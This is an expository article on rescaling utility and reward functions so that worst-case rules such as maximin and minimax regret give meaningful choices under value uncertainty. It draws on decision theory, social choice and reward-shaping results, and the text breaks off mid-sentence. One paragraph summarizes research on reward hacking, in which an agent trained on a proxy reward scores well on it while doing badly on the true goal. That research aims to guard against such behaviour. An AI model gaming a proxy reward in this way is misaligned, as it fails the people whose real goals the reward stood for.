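# Putting utility functions on a common scale before applying maximin or minimax regret

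## Worst-case choice among utility functions, and why their scales are arbitrary

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might choose, with higher numbers for better options. Economists use utility functions to represent a person's preferences, and moral philosophers use them to represent how a theory ranks actions. Reinforcement learning researchers express an agent's goal as a reward function, which scores each step of the agent's behaviour, and use a policy's expected total reward as its utility. Decision theory usually assumes that the utility function is known and that the agent is uncertain only about facts. Sometimes, however, an agent must act without knowing which utility function is correct.

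One cautious response is to choose by the worst case, so that the result is tolerable whichever utility function is correct. But people pick each function's scale for convenience, and changing the scale of only one function can change the worst-case choice, even though that function still expresses the same preferences.

### Uncertainty about values

Alice has £20. She could spend it on a restaurant meal, or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) point out in *Moral Uncertainty* that Alice may know everything the money would do and still not know whether she ought to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. They think people should often be morally uncertain in this way, because ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident. Experimental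 subjects who say they are 98 per cent certain are wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

A *value hypothesis* is a candidate for the correct utility function, reward function or moral theory. Alice has at least two, one that gives strangers great weight and one that gives them little.

Designers of artificial agents face a version of her problem, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call specification uncertainty. They assume that a designer could, given enough time, write down their own preferences as a reward function. Until then, the designer does not know which function they would write, and so is uncertain about the reward even if they know every relevant fact. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why writing the function is hard. People struggle to put precise numbers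 on the strength of their preferences, and a reward function requires such numbers for every state and action. People also tend to confuse the immediate reward of a state with its usefulness for reaching other good states. Regan and Boutilier therefore ask the user only for upper and lower bounds, which leave a set of feasible reward functions, each of them a value hypothesis.

### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

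An agent that can attach a probability to each hypothesis may choose the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the sum of the option's values under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule like this as the default, provided the agent has well-defined probabilities and the hypotheses are comparable. An agent without probabilities can't calculate expected value. MacAskill and colleagues remark that, under uncertainty about facts, one might favour a worst-case rule for someone with no clue what probabilities to assign, and this reasoning extends naturally to uncertainty about values.

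Two prominent worst-case rules both start from an *option set*, the list of actions or policies the agent can choose from. Uᵢ(x) is the value of option x under hypothesis i.

To apply *maximin*, the agent finds each option's lowest value across the hypotheses, minᵢ Uᵢ(x), and chooses the option with the highest minimum.

The other rule, *minimax regret*, compares options by their *regret*, which is how far an option falls short of the best one. The regret of option x under hypothesis i is the highest value of Uᵢ(y) over all options y, minus Uᵢ(x). The agent finds each option's largest regret under any hypothesis and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

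Maximin is appealing because it protects against bad surprises. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply it to agents trained on a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one. Such an agent can score well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. They assume only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy over the behaviour of some reference policy, and they train the agent to do as well as it can under the least favourable reward function with that correlation. In their experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than policies from an earlier method that optimizes a single proxy and penalizes departures from the reference policy.

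Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to maximin, which they argue leads to conservative policies. By contrast, a policy has regret under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that same function. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, then no other policy would have beaten it by more than δ, whichever feasible reward function is the true one. This guarantee is informative as long as δ represents the same amount under each of those functions.

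### Why the comparison comes free with facts

Maximin and minimax regret were used for uncertainty about facts before anyone applied them to uncertainty about values. Regan and Boutilier trace minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes minimax regret as a common criterion when probabilities are missing, but says researchers had only recently proposed it for imprecisely specified utility functions.

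In the original setting of worst-case choice, the agent has one utility function and several possible states of the world. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses a single welfare function w(c, s) for the value of action c in state s. In one of his examples, a planner must choose between two medical treatments and knows only a range for the average outcome of each. Suppose the first treatment saves between 40 and 50 per cent of patients and the second between 30 and 90 per cent. Maximin favours the first, since 40 is more than 30. Minimax regret favours the second, because choosing it could fall short of the alternative by at most 20 percentage points (50 minus 30), while choosing the first could fall short by up to 50 (90 minus 40). If the planner may divide the patients, minimax regret assigns five sevenths of them to the second treatment by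 Manski's formula, while maximin still assigns everyone to the first.

People may disagree about which rule is wiser here, but every comparison in the argument is meaningful. A 40 per cent survival rate in one state of the world is better than a 30 per cent rate in another because the planner cares about survival in both and measures it in the same way. If the planner rescaled the welfare function, say by counting each survivor as 10 points and adding 7 to every total, the same change would apply in every state, and neither rule's choice would change.

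With several value hypotheses there are several functions, each with a scale of its own, and nothing obliges anyone to rescale them together.

### Two numbers are free, and gambles fix the rest

A ranking of options doesn't contain enough information to determine a useful utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two pairs of options, one with utilities 2 and 4 and the other with utilities 0 and 5. A 50-50 lottery over the first pair has an expected utility of 3, compared with 2.5 for the second. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the ranking of the four options the same but raises the second lottery's expected utility to 5, which reverses the comparison.

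Preferences among gambles supply the missing information. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to use them. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until they find the lottery exactly as attractive as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's value lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam has value 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have value 3/4, the expected value of the lottery.

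The 0 and the 1 did not come from the traveller. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, the same preferences give Bangkok a value of 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. In general, give Amsterdam the value b and Cardiff the value a + b, where a is any number greater than 0. If p is the chance of Cardiff that makes the lottery as good as Bangkok, then Bangkok's value is

p(a + b) + (1 − p)b = ap + b.

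The traveller's preferences determine p, but whoever writes down the numbers chooses a and b. The same method gives values to destinations outside the original range. If the traveller finds Cardiff exactly as good as an even chance of Dublin or Amsterdam, Dublin has value 2 on the first scale and 9 on the second.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the construction works for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions. They also proved that two utility functions represent the same preferences among gambles exactly when they are related by a *positive affine transformation*, meaning that if one is u, the other is au + b, with a greater than 0. (The two holiday scales are related by a = 4 and b = 1.) The constant b moves the *zero point*, the option or value that counts as 0, so we can't tell from the numbers whether Amsterdam is a good holiday or a dreadful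 one. The factor a changes the *unit*, the size of the value difference that counts as 1. Neither change affects ratios of differences, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff on every such scale.

Liu and colleagues had to deal with this freedom before they could look for a worst case. They require every candidate reward function to have the same mean M and standard deviation V over the behaviour of the reference policy. They then show that, because all the candidates share M and V, the values of these constants don't affect which policy is best, and set them to 0 and 1. If each candidate could have its own mean, there would always be another with a lower mean, and the worst case would have no lower bound.

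### The likeness to comparing people

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare utility between people. Suppose two travellers both rank the three cities as above and both accept the 3/4 lottery as a fair substitute for Bangkok. Their utility functions can then be identical. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one may love Cardiff while the other merely finds it the least bad of the three. Their preferences alone do not determine which traveller gains more from going there.

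*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, describes the problem of comparing moral theories as "formally analogous" to that of comparing utility between people. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Adopting it is wrong according to average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by wellbeing per person. Rejecting it is wrong according to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, because that sum would double. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask whether adopting the policy is a worse mistake under average utilitarianism than rejecting it is under total utilitarianism, because expected value also depends on how the two theories' units compare.

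Comparing utilities across rival value hypotheses has the same mathematical form as comparing them across people. In both cases we don't know how the utility scales relate, so methods for comparing people's utilities are candidates for comparing hypotheses too. The likeness is only mathematical, because a choice that neglects one of two people wrongs someone, whereas at most one of two rival hypotheses is correct.

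### Five options and two hypotheses

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose an agent has two value hypotheses, U1 and U2, and five options, A to E. Option C is the status quo, which is what happens if the agent changes nothing. The agent must pick one option without randomizing or mixing, because mixtures can change the answer, as they did for the medical planner.

| Option | U1 | U2 | Lowest value | Regret under U1 | Regret under U2 | Largest regret |
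|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| B | 70 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| C (status quo) | 45 | 6 | 6 | 55 | 4 | 55 |
| D | 30 | 8 | **8** | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The hypotheses rank the options in opposite orders, so no option is better than another under both. Maximin selects D, whose lowest value is 8. Minimax regret selects A, whose largest regret is 10. Expected value also selects A if U1's probability is above one in seven.

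Maximin and minimax regret seem to choose differently here because of the size of the numbers, not because maximin is timid and minimax regret is bold. Each rule in effect follows one hypothesis, and the size of the numbers determines which. U2 has small numbers, so the lowest value for each of options A to D is its U2 value. Maximin therefore amounts to maximizing U2, except that it rejects E for its 0 under U1. U1 has large numbers, so the largest regret for each of options B to E is its regret under U1, and minimax regret picks the option with the highest U1 value.

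Multiplying every U2 value by 100 gives the options U2 values of 0, 500, 600, 800 and 1,000. This doesn't change the preferences that U2 expresses. For example, B is still exactly as good under U2 as an even chance of A or E. But maximin now selects B, whose lowest value is 70. Minimax regret, which previously selected A, now selects E, whose largest regret is 100. The minimax regret choice has changed from the worst option under U2 to the best, even though the agent has learned nothing about either hypothesis.

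Whether the original choice of A was meaningful depends on where the numbers came from, which the table doesn't show. If both columns count the same thing, such as years of healthy life under two views about whose lives matter, then far more is at stake under U1, and it makes sense to accept a regret of 10 to avoid one of 100. If an analyst instead built each column separately from preferences among gambles, and arbitrarily set the top of one at 100 and the top of the other at 10, the tenfold difference reflects only that choice of scale.

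## Working out what each rule needs to compare

Setting a common scale takes work, and no rule uses every feature of the scale. For example, moving one function's zero point can change which option is best under maximin but never under minimax regret, so an agent that intends to use minimax regret doesn't need to align the zero points.

We can find out what a rule depends on by looking for changes to the utilities that never change its choice. If moving the zero points never changes the choice, we don't need to decide where they belong.

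Two kinds of comparability matter most, and either can hold without the other. *Level comparability* means that we can meaningfully compare an option's value under one hypothesis with an option's value under another, for example by saying that D is better under U1 than A is under U2. *Unit comparability* means that we can meaningfully compare the sizes of value differences across hypotheses, for example by saying that moving from A to B loses more under U1 than it gains under U2.

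### Levels for maximin, units for minimax regret

Let φ be any strictly increasing function, and replace every value Uᵢ(x) by φ(Uᵢ(x)). An increasing function keeps numbers in the same order, so an option's lowest value is still its lowest:

minᵢ φ(Uᵢ(x)) = φ(minᵢ Uᵢ(x)).

The option with the highest minimum before the change therefore still has the highest minimum after it, even if φ stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others so that differences can no longer be compared. Maximin uses only the order of the values from all the hypotheses in a single list, and level comparability makes that order meaningful.

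The proof requires the same φ for every hypothesis. If we add 1,000 to U1 alone, each option's lowest value is its U2 value, and maximin's choice changes from D to E. If we subtract 1,000 from U1 instead, each option's lowest value is its U1 value, and maximin selects A. Neither shift changes the difference between any two options' values under the same utility function, so unit comparability isn't enough for maximin.

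For minimax regret, write Mᵢ for the best value available under hypothesis i, and replace each Uᵢ(x) by aUᵢ(x) + bᵢ. The factor a is the same positive number for all the hypotheses, while the shifts bᵢ may differ. The best value becomes aMᵢ + bᵢ, and the regret of x becomes

(aMᵢ + bᵢ) − (aUᵢ(x) + bᵢ) = a(Mᵢ − Uᵢ(x)).

The shifts cancel and every regret is multiplied by the same positive factor, a, so the option with the smallest maximum regret stays the same. These changes also preserve the ranking of options by expected value. If pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i, the expected value of x becomes a times its old value plus Σpᵢbᵢ, which is the same for every option.

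Minimax regret and expected value can each select a different option when one utility function is rescaled separately. Multiplying U2 by 100 moved minimax regret from A to E, and it does the same to expected value if the hypotheses are equally probable. Level comparability is not enough for either rule. Taking the square root of every number in the example keeps all ten values in order, and maximin still selects D. However, minimax regret moves from A, whose largest regret is now about 3.2, to B, whose largest regret is about 1.6. Expected value with equal probabilities also moves from A to B.

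### Competitive ratio and a fixed zero

Some rules don't need a common unit. One is based on the *competitive ratio*, which computer scientists use to judge online algorithms, which must act before they have seen all their input. Brafman and Tennenholtz define the rule in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*. The agent divides the best attainable value by each option's own value and picks the option whose largest ratio is smallest. They assume that all values are above 0.

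Equivalently, the rule computes the share of the best value that each option achieves, Uᵢ(x)/Mᵢ, and picks the option whose smallest share is largest. This version also works with the zeros in the example. *Fine Control of Conservatism for Robust Optimization by Adjustable Regret* (2021) describes the rule as a relative form of minimax regret, because regret divided by the best value is 1 minus this share.

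Multiplying Uᵢ by a positive number aᵢ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, which leaves the fraction unchanged, so each hypothesis can have its own unit. In the example, the rule selects B, which achieves 70 per cent of the best value under U1 and 50 per cent under U2. Multiplying U2 by 100 doesn't change the choice. But adding 1,000 to U1 makes the rule select E, and adding 1,000 to both functions makes it select A.

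The rule therefore needs a zero that can't be chosen arbitrarily. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives an example for people's utilities. There might be an independent norm of wellbeing such that adding a person to the population is an improvement if their wellbeing is above it. If so, we can assign the value 0 to that norm.

Giving the hypotheses a shared zero isn't enough if that zero can still move. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that a rule unaffected by common shifts and separate rescalings must also be unaffected by separate shifts. For example, suppose we halve U1, add 1,000 to both functions, double U1, and subtract 1,000 from both. Each step is a common shift or a rescaling of one function, but together they raise U1 by 1,000 and leave U2 unchanged.

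The table collects these results. For expected value it assumes that the two hypotheses are equally probable.

| Rule | Changes that never alter the choice | What the rule needs | Original choice | 1,000 added to U1 | U2 multiplied by 100 | Square root of every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | One increasing function applied to all hypotheses | Level comparability | D | E | B | D |
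| Minimax regret | Separate shifts with a common rescaling | Unit comparability | A | A | E | B |
| Expected value | Separate shifts with a common rescaling | Unit comparability | A | A | E | B |
| Competitive ratio | Separate rescalings | A fixed zero under each hypothesis | B | E | B | B |

Adding 1,000 to U1 or multiplying U2 by 100 does not change any hypothesis's preferences, but each of the four rules in the table changes its choice under at least one of these transformations. So none of the rules can be used on separately constructed utility functions until someone has fixed a zero point, a unit or both.

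### Minimax regret as maximin with the best options at zero

Although maximin and minimax regret need different comparisons, minimax regret is a form of maximin. Shift each function so that its best option has value 0, and call the result Vᵢ, so that Vᵢ(x) = Uᵢ(x) − Mᵢ. This is the regret of x with a minus sign in front. Hence

minᵢ Vᵢ(x) = −maxᵢ (Mᵢ − Uᵢ(x)),

and the option with the highest lowest value on the shifted scales is the option with the smallest largest regret on the original ones. In the example, the shift lowers U1 by 100 and U2 by 10. The lowest values of options A to E are then −10, −30, −55, −70 and −100, and maximin selects A, as minimax regret did.

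If the best values are already equal, the shift is the same for every hypothesis. A common shift never changes maximin's choice, so the two rules must agree on the original numbers. For example, adding 90 to U2 makes both functions peak at 100. The lowest values are then 90, 70, 45, 30 and 0, and both rules select A.

With several value hypotheses, choosing between maximin and minimax regret involves deciding both what kind of caution is wise and how to align the utility scales. Minimax regret aligns them at each hypothesis's best available option. Someone who prefers maximin needs a reason to align them elsewhere.

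The competitive ratio belongs to the same family. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that logarithms turn ratios into differences:

log (Mᵢ/Uᵢ(x)) = log Mᵢ − log Uᵢ(x).

The right-hand side is the regret of x computed with log Uᵢ in place of Uᵢ. Multiplying Uᵢ by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so rescaling each utility function separately doesn't affect the competitive ratio, just as shifting each one separately doesn't affect minimax regret.

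Brafman and Tennenholtz use these conversions to prove that if maximin can reproduce an agent's choices from some table of values, then minimax regret and the competitive ratio can each do so from another table. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell which rule produced them. In their setting, the observer may assign whatever values fit. A value hypothesis is less flexible because it includes preferences among gambles, which taking logarithms would change.

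### Milnor's axioms, and states whose payoffs do not overlap

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compares rules for choosing when the possible states of the world have no probabilities. The choice is set out in a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. One of Milnor's axioms, *column linearity*, requires that adding a constant to every entry in one column never change the choice. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call this "bonus invariance", since a bonus that arrives in one state whatever the agent does gives no reason to act differently. If the columns are value hypotheses, the axiom means that the choice doesn't depend on each hypothesis's zero point. Minimax regret and expected value satisfy the axiom, but maximin doesn't.

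Column linearity is a strong requirement. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, reports Milnor's theorem that only one rule satisfies it together with three other conditions:

- The rule ranks the options, and adding or removing other options never changes how it ranks two of them.
- It never chooses an option if another is better in every state.
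- Relabelling the options or the states makes no difference, a condition called symmetry.

The one rule is to give every state equal weight and choose the option with the highest total. d'Aspremont and Gevers later adapted the proof to social choice. To see how the proof works, take two options with values (7, 3) and (4, 6), which both total 10. By symmetry, putting an option's values in increasing order doesn't change how good it is, so we can compare (3, 7) with (4, 6). By column linearity, we can subtract 3 from the first column and 6 from the second, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). In increasing order these are both (0, 1), so the options are equally good. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals.

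Minimax regret satisfies column linearity, is symmetric and never picks an option that another beats in every state. By Milnor's theorem it must therefore violate the remaining condition, that adding an option never changes the ranking of the existing ones. An option's regret depends on the best option available in each state, so a new option can change the regrets of all the others and reverse the ranking of two of them. The ranking stays the same if, in every state, some existing option does at least as well as the new one (Puppe and Schlag 2006, *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*). Maximin's ranking of two options never depends on what else is available, but it does depend on the zero points.

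Puppe and Schlag also found a gap in the case for these rules. Milnor gave sets of axioms that single out maximin and minimax regret, and both sets include symmetry. Symmetry lets us swap two states, but this presupposes that the payoffs possible in one state are also possible in the other. Puppe and Schlag consider a firm whose every payoff in a recession is lower than any payoff in a boom. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in a recession and 10, 20 and 25 in a boom. One option pays 0 in a recession or 20 in a boom, and another pays 1 in a recession or 10 in a boom. Maximin selects the second option because 1 is more than 0, and the boom payoffs never affect its choice in this setting. But a rule that applies maximin to the boom payoffs alone also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin, and it selects the first option.

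They show that if the payoff ranges overlap and one further condition about mixing in a certain payoff holds, the axioms again single out maximin. The ranges overlap when the best outcome in each state is strictly better than the worst outcome in every other state. They prove a similar result for minimax regret. Without overlap, the axioms for minimax regret also allow the agent to ignore either the good states or the bad ones. Regret uses only differences within each state, but the axioms don't require a difference of 10 in one state to count for as much as a difference of 10 in another.

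Puppe and Schlag assume a single preference ordering over outcomes across all states, so whether two ranges overlap is a fact about the agent's preferences. Value hypotheses constructed separately share no such ordering. In the five-option example, the U1 values run from 0 to 100 and the U2 values from 0 to 10, so the ranges overlap. Adding 1,000 to U1 separates them without changing any preference, and maximin then amounts to maximizing U2. The axioms can't support maximin or minimax regret for value hypotheses until something else relates the scales.

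### The same question about people

Economists organized these distinctions into a general theory while studying how to combine the interests of different people. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could rank its options using only each person's ranking of them. Roberts credits Amartya Sen with extending the problem in 1970 to allow more information than rankings. Sen's *social welfare functional* is a rule that takes a utility function for each person and returns a ranking of the options. An invariance condition specifies what the numbers mean. For instance, if only differences are comparable between people, adding a constant to all of one person's utilities must not change the ranking.

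We can apply the theory here by putting hypotheses in the place of people. The results show how far the available comparisons determine the rule:

- With unit comparability alone, d’Aspremont and Gevers prove that the rule must rank options by total utility. They assume that it treats people alike, that it prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that its ranking of two options depends only on those two options' utilities. Without equal treatment, Roberts reports, people may have different weights, which leaves room for probabilities in the case of hypotheses.
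- With level comparability alone, similar conditions and a mild requirement of equity lead to *leximin*. This is maximin with a way of breaking ties, which is to compare the next-lowest values.
- With both kinds of comparability, according to Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, the remaining rules for three or more people are leximin and those that always favour the higher total.

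Minimax regret is missing from this list, even though it needs only unit comparability, because the theorems assume that the ranking of two options never depends on a third.

Even with both kinds of comparability, there is little room for compromise between the average and the worst case. In Roberts's two-person example, a rule treats utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. If only comparisons of levels and differences have meaning, we may halve or double every distance from 10. The rule must then also treat (10, 10) as equal to (9, 12) and to (6, 18), so it can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. For the same reason, an agent that wants to be cautious about value hypotheses only when the stakes are high needs a standard for what counts as high, as well as a common scale.

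### When nothing is comparable

Suppose now that no comparison across hypotheses has any meaning. One might hope that the extra information in each function, which comes from preferences among gambles, would be enough, but Sen proved that it isn't. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of hypotheses, two or more. Then no rule that returns a complete and transitive ranking can meet all of these conditions:

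- It works for every possible list of utility functions, one for each hypothesis.
- If every hypothesis ranks x above y, the rule ranks x above y.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on the values of x and y under the hypotheses. This is Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- Replacing each Uᵢ by aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ, with every aᵢ greater than 0, never changes the ranking.
- No hypothesis is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences the rule always follows.

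The extra information is lost because independence leaves the rule with only two numbers from each hypothesis. To rank A and B, the rule can use only the values 100 and 70 from U1 and 0 and 5 from U2. But rescaling and shifting each function separately can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, 100 and 70 could become 1 and 0, while 0 and 5 could become 0 and 1,000,000. The rule is left with only the rankings, in which U1 favours A and U2 favours B, so Arrow's original theorem applies. As d'Aspremont and Gevers observe, it takes at least three values to compare gains usefully.

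With two hypotheses, the rest of the proof is short if we also assume that the ranking depends only on the options' values, not their names. (Blackorby and Bossert show that this follows from independence if options with equal values under every hypothesis always tie.) The rule must then treat every conflict between U1 and U2 the same way, by always following U1, always following U2, or always ranking the options as tied.

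Ties lead to a contradiction. Add an option F, with value 60 under U1 and 4 under U2. The hypotheses disagree about B and C, so B ties with C. They also disagree about F and C, so F ties with C. Transitivity makes B and F tie, but B is better than F under both hypotheses. The rule must therefore take the same side in every conflict, and that hypothesis is the dictator. (If the other hypothesis is indifferent between two options, the dictator still prevails. We can compare both with an option that lies between them under the dictator and below them under the other.)

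A rule that is unaffected by rescaling and shifting each utility function separately has to give up one of the other requirements. Letting the rule contradict unanimous hypotheses has little appeal. Giving up transitivity allows majority voting among the hypotheses, but three of them can produce a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Letting one hypothesis dictate the choice is less objectionable than letting one person do so, but it gives no protection if that hypothesis is wrong, and such protection was the reason for considering the worst case. If the agent's own hypotheses agree closely enough to avoid the problem, it might also limit the rule to lists of hypotheses that do.

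The remaining possibility is to give up independence and use other options to compare the strength of people's preferences. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that anyone who bases comparisons on preferences alone must do this, because the only evidence that one person's preference is stronger than another's is how each ranks the two options against further alternatives. Their rule scales each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and then adds them up. Rescaling or shifting each person's utilities separately no longer affects the result, but the ranking of two options can now depend on a third. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, goes further and considers it a mistake to have imposed independence at all, which he blames on the unreflective use of logical positivism in welfare economics. Users of minimax regret have less reason than others to object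 to giving up independence, since their rule already measures each option against the best one available.

All of this assumes that comparisons across hypotheses are meaningless. Roberts distinguishes that case from one in which the comparisons are meaningful but the agent lacks the information to make them. In the second case there is a correct common scale, and the agent can try to estimate it.

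## Removing differences between reward functions that do not affect behaviour

When a value hypothesis is a reward function, its scale is harder to see than that of a plain utility function. A designer can spread the same total reward over an agent's steps in many ways, so two reward functions can differ at every step and still rank all policies the same way. Researchers who compare reward functions have developed methods for removing such differences. Most of these methods also rescale the functions, which can make the results look like utilities on a common scale.

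### Reward, return and potential shaping

A reinforcement learning agent moves between states by taking actions. Its reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each *transition*, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. A *policy* specifies how the agent acts in each state. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps after the start multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Policies are the options here, and a policy's value under a hypothesis is its expected return.

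Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, because an agent learns slowly if it is rewarded only for reaching its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer is *potential shaping*, in which the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′.

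Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added in the first bracket and subtracted in the second, and the later potentials cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every run from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. If the start state is random, every policy's expected return changes by the average of −Φ(s₀).

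The argument requires the final state to have potential 0 if the task ends after a finite number of steps, because otherwise the leftover term does not vanish. It also requires the potentials to stay fixed, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares methods that adapt their extra rewards during training.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the rewards, other than potential shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the agent choose a worse policy in some environment.

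Multiplying all rewards by a positive number λ multiplies every return by λ. Shaping and scaling together therefore turn a policy's expected return J into λJ + b, which is a positive affine transformation. Shaping moves the zero point and scaling changes the unit. Maximin depends on zero points and minimax regret doesn't, so shaping one hypothesis's reward function can change which policy maximin chooses but not which one minimax regret chooses.

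Suppose a robot starts at its base and can either stay there or go to a work site, from which it can't return. Let γ be 1/2, so that a constant reward of r per step gives a return of 2r. Of two value hypotheses, R1 gives 1 for each step that ends at the base and 4 for each step that ends at the site, while R2 gives 3 and 2 respectively.

We now shape R1 with a potential of −10 at the base and 0 at the site. A step spent at the base gains ½(−10) + 10 = 5, so its reward rises from 1 to 6. The step from the base to the site gains 10, so its reward rises from 4 to 14. Later steps at the site still earn 4 each. The robot that stays at the base now has a return of 12, and the robot that goes to the site has a return of 14 + ½ × 8 = 18.

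| Return under | Stay | Go | Regret of staying | Regret of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 after shaping | 12 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| R2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

With the original R1, both rules select going, whose lowest return is 4 and whose largest regret is 2. With the shaped R1, minimax regret still selects going, but maximin selects staying, whose lowest return is now 6.

### Redistributing reward over successor states

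Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 for arriving in the first state and 0 for arriving in the second, while another, otherwise identical, gives 5 either way. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so replacing one with the other can't affect maximin or minimax regret.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls such a change *S′-redistribution*, a term from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). Whether a change qualifies depends on the transition probabilities. If the first state became more likely than the second, the two reward functions would no longer be equivalent. If a transition can't happen, its reward can be any number.

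Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

### EPIC: one representative, then a correlation

*Canonicalization* maps reward functions to the same representative if they differ only in ways that do not affect behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) used it to measure how far a learned reward function is from the true one. The usual test was to train a policy on the learned function and see how well it did, but this can miss errors. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent will go to A, so the test will not reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the state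 the user likes least.

Their method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, treats reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping and a positive factor. It first removes the shaping by computing

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions, and E is the average over those draws. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for leaving s, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two effects cancel. The potential of s′ cancels similarly, and the last term removes any constant.

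In the robot example, suppose R1 also gives 1 for the impossible trip from the site back to the base, and that states are drawn uniformly. A step from either place then has an average reward of 2.5, and the canonical reward for staying at the base is 1 + 1.25 − 2.5 − 1.25 = −1.5. After shaping, the average is 10 for steps from the base, 0 for steps from the site and 5 overall, so the canonical reward for staying at the base is also −1.5 (6 + 5 − 10 − 2.5). The original and shaped versions of R1 both have canonical rewards of −1.5 for arriving at the base and 1.5 for arriving at the site. R2 has canonical rewards of 0.5 for arriving at the base and −0.5 for arriving at the site.

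EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between two canonical reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and defines their distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance ranges from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposites. Skalse and colleagues show that this is the same as dividing each canonical function by its weighted L2 norm (the square root of its average squared value) and halving the distance between the results. R1 is divided by 1.5 and R2 by 0.5. The results are exact opposites, so the EPIC distance between R1 and R2 is 1.

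Shaping has to be removed before dividing each reward function by its norm, even if the only decision rule used is minimax regret. Shaping can't change a regret directly, but it can inflate the norm and so shrink every regret under that hypothesis. Before canonicalization, the rewards of the shaped R1 are 6, 14, −4 and 4, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 instead of 1.5. Dividing by 6.4 would cut the regret of staying from 6 to about 0.9, while dividing R2 by its own standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the regret of going from 2 to 4. Minimax regret would then switch to staying.

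Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the harm from optimizing the wrong reward function. If an agent follows the best policy for R_B when R_A is correct, its regret under R_A is at most

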